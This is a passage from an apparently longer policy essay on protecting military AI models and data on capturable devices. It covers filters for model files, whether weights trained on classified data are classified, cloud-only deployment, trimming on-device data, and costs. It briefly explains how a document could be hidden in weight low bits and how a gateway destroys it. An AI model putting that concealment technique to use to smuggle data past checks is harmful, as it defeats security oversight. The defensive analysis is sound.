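An AI model may also have to move from the secret network to a lower classification level, for example after engineers have retrained a target detector on classified pictures. A filter should accept only model formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels, because some formats can carry code that runs when a computer opens the file. The filter can also check that the layers have the expected size, that the developer signed the file, and that the list of target classes contains no unexpected names.

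A filter cannot determine what a model's weights reveal. It can find a code name in a document by matching a string of letters, but what a model has learned is spread over many weights, and no single weight means anything on its own.

Someone could even hide a document in the weights on purpose. In a detector with three million 16-bit weights, replacing the last bit of every weight would make room for 375 kilobytes, or almost 190 pages of text. Each weight would change by at most about 0.1 percent, which would hardly affect the detector's accuracy. The gateway can destroy such a message by setting the last bits at random, much as it re-encodes a video. It cannot remove what the model learned from classified pictures this way, because that knowledge is the reason for sending the model.

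Staff can also test the model before releasing it, for example by trying to make it repeat its training data. Such tests can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, so the decision to release a model has to depend mainly on what it was trained on. Its developers can keep a signed record that links the approved training data to the finished model file, and the gateway can check that the file matches the record.

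### Is a model trained on secrets itself secret?

Public US rules do not clearly establish what should be kept off a device or how to control that. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the system for classifying national security information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees that system and publishes the order's definitions. These cover information "regardless of its physical form" and require anyone who generates classified information "in new form" to carry over its markings.

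If a model can reproduce a secret report, its weights contain that report in a new form, so the order seems to apply. It is much less clear whether the order covers a detector that has only become better at recognising a certain radar. Training on the pictures changed the detector's weights, but the weights do not restate any of them.

Newer guidance does not settle whether training on classified information makes a model's weights classified. A March 2026 notice from ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems that are not accredited for it, but does not address this question. DoD's (2025) AI cybersecurity guide tells programmes to record where their training data came from, because this helps them categorise the finished system, and to include the weights when they dispose of a system. The guide leaves differences between classification levels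 to other policies.

DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) reported that a Pentagon task force was writing guidance on this subject. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the task force, was mostly concerned with a related problem, that a language model can combine many unclassified facts, such as details from maintenance manuals, into something the military would want to keep secret.

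The decision often falls to the official responsible for each programme, who writes a guide that lists what is classified and at what level. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) allows hardware to be classified if an enemy could exploit it to reveal classified information. An ordinary commercial part cannot be classified unless someone has modified it to work differently, although the fact that a certain weapon uses the part may be. By analogy, an unmodified public detection model would stay unclassified in any weapon, but a version trained on secret radar images might not.

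Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* takes the cautious position that a model inherits the classification of its training data. This is a contractor's view, not a published federal rule. It is easy to apply, but one Secret picture among 100,000 would make the whole detector Secret, and every $50 targeting module that carried it would need the protection required for Secret data. A developer could avoid this by training one version without the Secret pictures for cheap drones and another with them for aircraft that usually come back.

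#### The case for a looser rule

*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), a law-journal comment, discusses a different set of rules, those that protect Americans' personal data in intelligence work. Interim guidance from November 2024 applies these rules, including those on searching, keeping and sharing records, to agencies that train a model on such data. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for model weights, because nobody can look up or delete a single record in them. Cautious agencies may then stop adapting models themselves and buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect.

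Feldman accepts that models sometimes memorise passages but considers the risk increasingly manageable. One proposal is a safe harbour, a legal exemption for models built with verifiable privacy protections such as differential privacy.

Differential privacy suits personal data better than military secrets because it hides the influence of any single record, and a military secret may be a fact that thousands of records share. If 10,000 training pictures all show the same secret antenna, a model trained without one of them still learns what the antenna looks like. Feldman's argument is also about responsible staff using a model inside an agency, whereas a captor can spend months trying to extract the memorised passages.

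Developers can avoid part of the problem by using a retrieval system, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can then travel with a forward unit while the database of secret documents stays on the secret network.

The Pentagon may soon have to answer this question for much larger models. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train copies of commercial models in an accredited data centre. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns that sharing one such model across the whole department could expose secrets to staff without the right clearance. Anyone who captured the model's weights could also extract any secret that staff can get by questioning it.

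### Models that stay in the cloud

A supplier can keep its model off captured devices by never allowing it on any device at the front. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (published 28 February 2026, updated 2 March) describes an arrangement in which the company supplies its models for classified work only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems around them, and does not put them on edge devices. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

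OpenAI says it keeps its models in the cloud to prevent them from powering fully autonomous weapons, which it says would require the models to run on the weapon itself. Keeping them in the cloud also lets the company check how the military uses them. GovAI had expected that companies might keep their models out of combat zones for fear of theft, but OpenAI does not mention that risk. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at the same time was also about the use of its models, for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

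A captor cannot take OpenAI's weights from a tablet that never stored them, but may still find the model's earlier answers on it. If the tablet is unlocked and connected, the captor can also query the model as the tablet's owner could, until someone cuts off access.

The main disadvantage of keeping a model in the cloud is that it becomes unavailable when the link fails. A unit that needs a language model while the link is down has to use a different one, probably with open weights. OpenAI has published open-weight models, including the one EdgeRunner 20B is based on, and its cloud-only terms cannot keep those off a device.

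### Making a loss matter less

Another approach is to accept that the enemy will capture devices and store as little information as possible on each one. For an attritable drone like the Dive-LD, the information on board has to be as expendable as the hardware.

The most direct method is to load only the data that one mission needs. Suppose a brigade is responsible for a 30 by 20 kilometre area and a squad operates in a 5 by 4 kilometre part of it. A tablet that holds only the squad's area shows a thirtieth of the brigade's map. If the tablet also deletes sightings after a day, a captor learns little about how the brigade usually moves.

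A one-way drone can discard its route as it flies. Its makers could encrypt each stretch of the route and its terrain images under a separate key, and have the drone destroy each key once it has passed that stretch. If the drone crashed three-quarters of the way along a route of 1,000 waypoints, its captor could read only the last 250. The captor would still learn where the drone was going, but not where it came from or which gap in the air defences it used. This method doesn't suit a drone that has to fly home the same way.

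#### Encrypted but unclassified networks

The US Army has applied a similar idea to its tactical networks. Its lowest-level units increasingly use networks it calls "secure but unclassified" or "sensitive but unclassified." The Army encrypts the traffic but does not treat it as classified, so the radios do not need the protection that Secret data requires.

The Army's published reasons are mostly practical. In Shephard Media's *AOC 2018* (2018), an Army official says that giving the smallest units radios with the highest level of encryption reduces range, uses more power and adds complexity. Washington Technology's *Army wants to improve interoperatibility with allies* (2019) adds that unclassified networks can use commercial mobile-phone and satellite links, are easier to operate and make it simpler to share data with allies. Janes (2023) reported that Army units in Europe and Africa were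 already running operations with partners on such a network. C4ISRNET traces the Army's Integrated Tactical Network, a mix of military and commercial equipment, to this idea.

The approach also limits the damage when the enemy captures a radio. Soldiers still have to report the loss and replace the radio's keys, but the radio was not approved for Secret data, and most of what it carried soon becomes outdated.

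In DefenseScoop's *For resiliency, the Army may look to rely more on commercial systems*, Raj Iyer, then the Army's chief information officer, went further and asked why the military needed a separate secret network at all if commercial encryption was good enough. Encryption protects traffic on a shared network well, but a separate network also limits how much a captor can reach with one unlocked tablet.

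Unclassified information can still help the enemy. Lugo's warning about combining facts applies to a captured tablet, where one message about fuel, another about a road and a third about a meeting time may together show where a unit will be the next morning. The new classification is safe only if the Army also limits how much of this information each device collects.

### What autonomy needs on board

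Keeping information off a device limits what the device can do by itself. The better an army prepares for losing its communications links, the more information its devices have to carry into enemy territory.

For small attack drones, this objection is weaker than it looks. The drone needs its model and the rest of its route, but it does not need old video, other units' sightings, the names of its crew or headquarters' reasons for choosing the target. If the drone is captured, the main loss is that the enemy can test decoys on the model, and the owner can limit that by retraining.

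Developers can also limit what the model reveals by training it on fewer target classes. A drone sent to find fuel trucks does not need to recognise air-defence radars, and if its model leaves them out, a captor who studies it learns nothing about how well the army can recognise his radars. The developers have to train the drone's model without the radar pictures, because if they only delete "radar" from the list of classes, the weights may still respond to radars. They then have to test and maintain several models instead of one.

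The objection is much stronger for systems whose value comes from secret data. A drone that learned to identify air-defence radars from classified recordings of their signals is useless without that training. An AI staff assistant has to read the operation plan to help with it. For such systems, the army must accept the risk of capture, protect the device much better, or keep the function on equipment further from the enemy.

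### What protection costs

The price of a device limits how much protection an army will buy for it. Suppose, for comparison, that certified encryption hardware and tamper sensors together cost $5,000 per device.

| Device | Price | Increase from $5,000 of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hornet attack drone | $5,000 | 100% |
| LUCAS attack drone | about $35,000 | 14% |
| Dive-LD underwater drone | about $2.5 million | 0.2% |

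With a budget of $35 million, an army could buy 1,000 unprotected LUCAS drones or 875 protected ones. Giving up 125 drones is hard to justify if the rest carry nothing worth protecting. The same protection for a Dive-LD would cost less than most spare parts. The added weight and power use also matter more on a small drone than on a large underwater vehicle.

Development adds to the cost of the parts. Adam warns that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so the Pentagon prefers to buy or modify an existing one. If a similar project cost $5 million, it would add $5,000 to the price of each of 1,000 LUCAS drones, or $25,000 (1 percent) to the price of each of 200 Dive-LDs. The delay may be worse than the cost, since a cheap drone can be obsolete before its new security hardware is ready.

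The price of a device is a poor guide to the harm its loss would do. An army should compare the cost of protecting the whole fleet with the cost of making the captured information useless. Suppose protecting the weights costs $200 per drone for 10,000 drones, or $2 million, while retraining the detector and updating every drone costs $300,000. The army could retrain and update six times for less than the protection would cost. If the enemy's new decoys force it to retrain every two months anyway, protecting the weights gains it very little.

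This argument does not apply to protections already built into the device, such as the disk encryption and secure boot on Jetson computers. The maker needs no extra parts, only engineers who can turn these features on correctly and manage the keys. That work is probably worth paying for even on a $5,000 drone, because the maker can do most of it once for the whole fleet.
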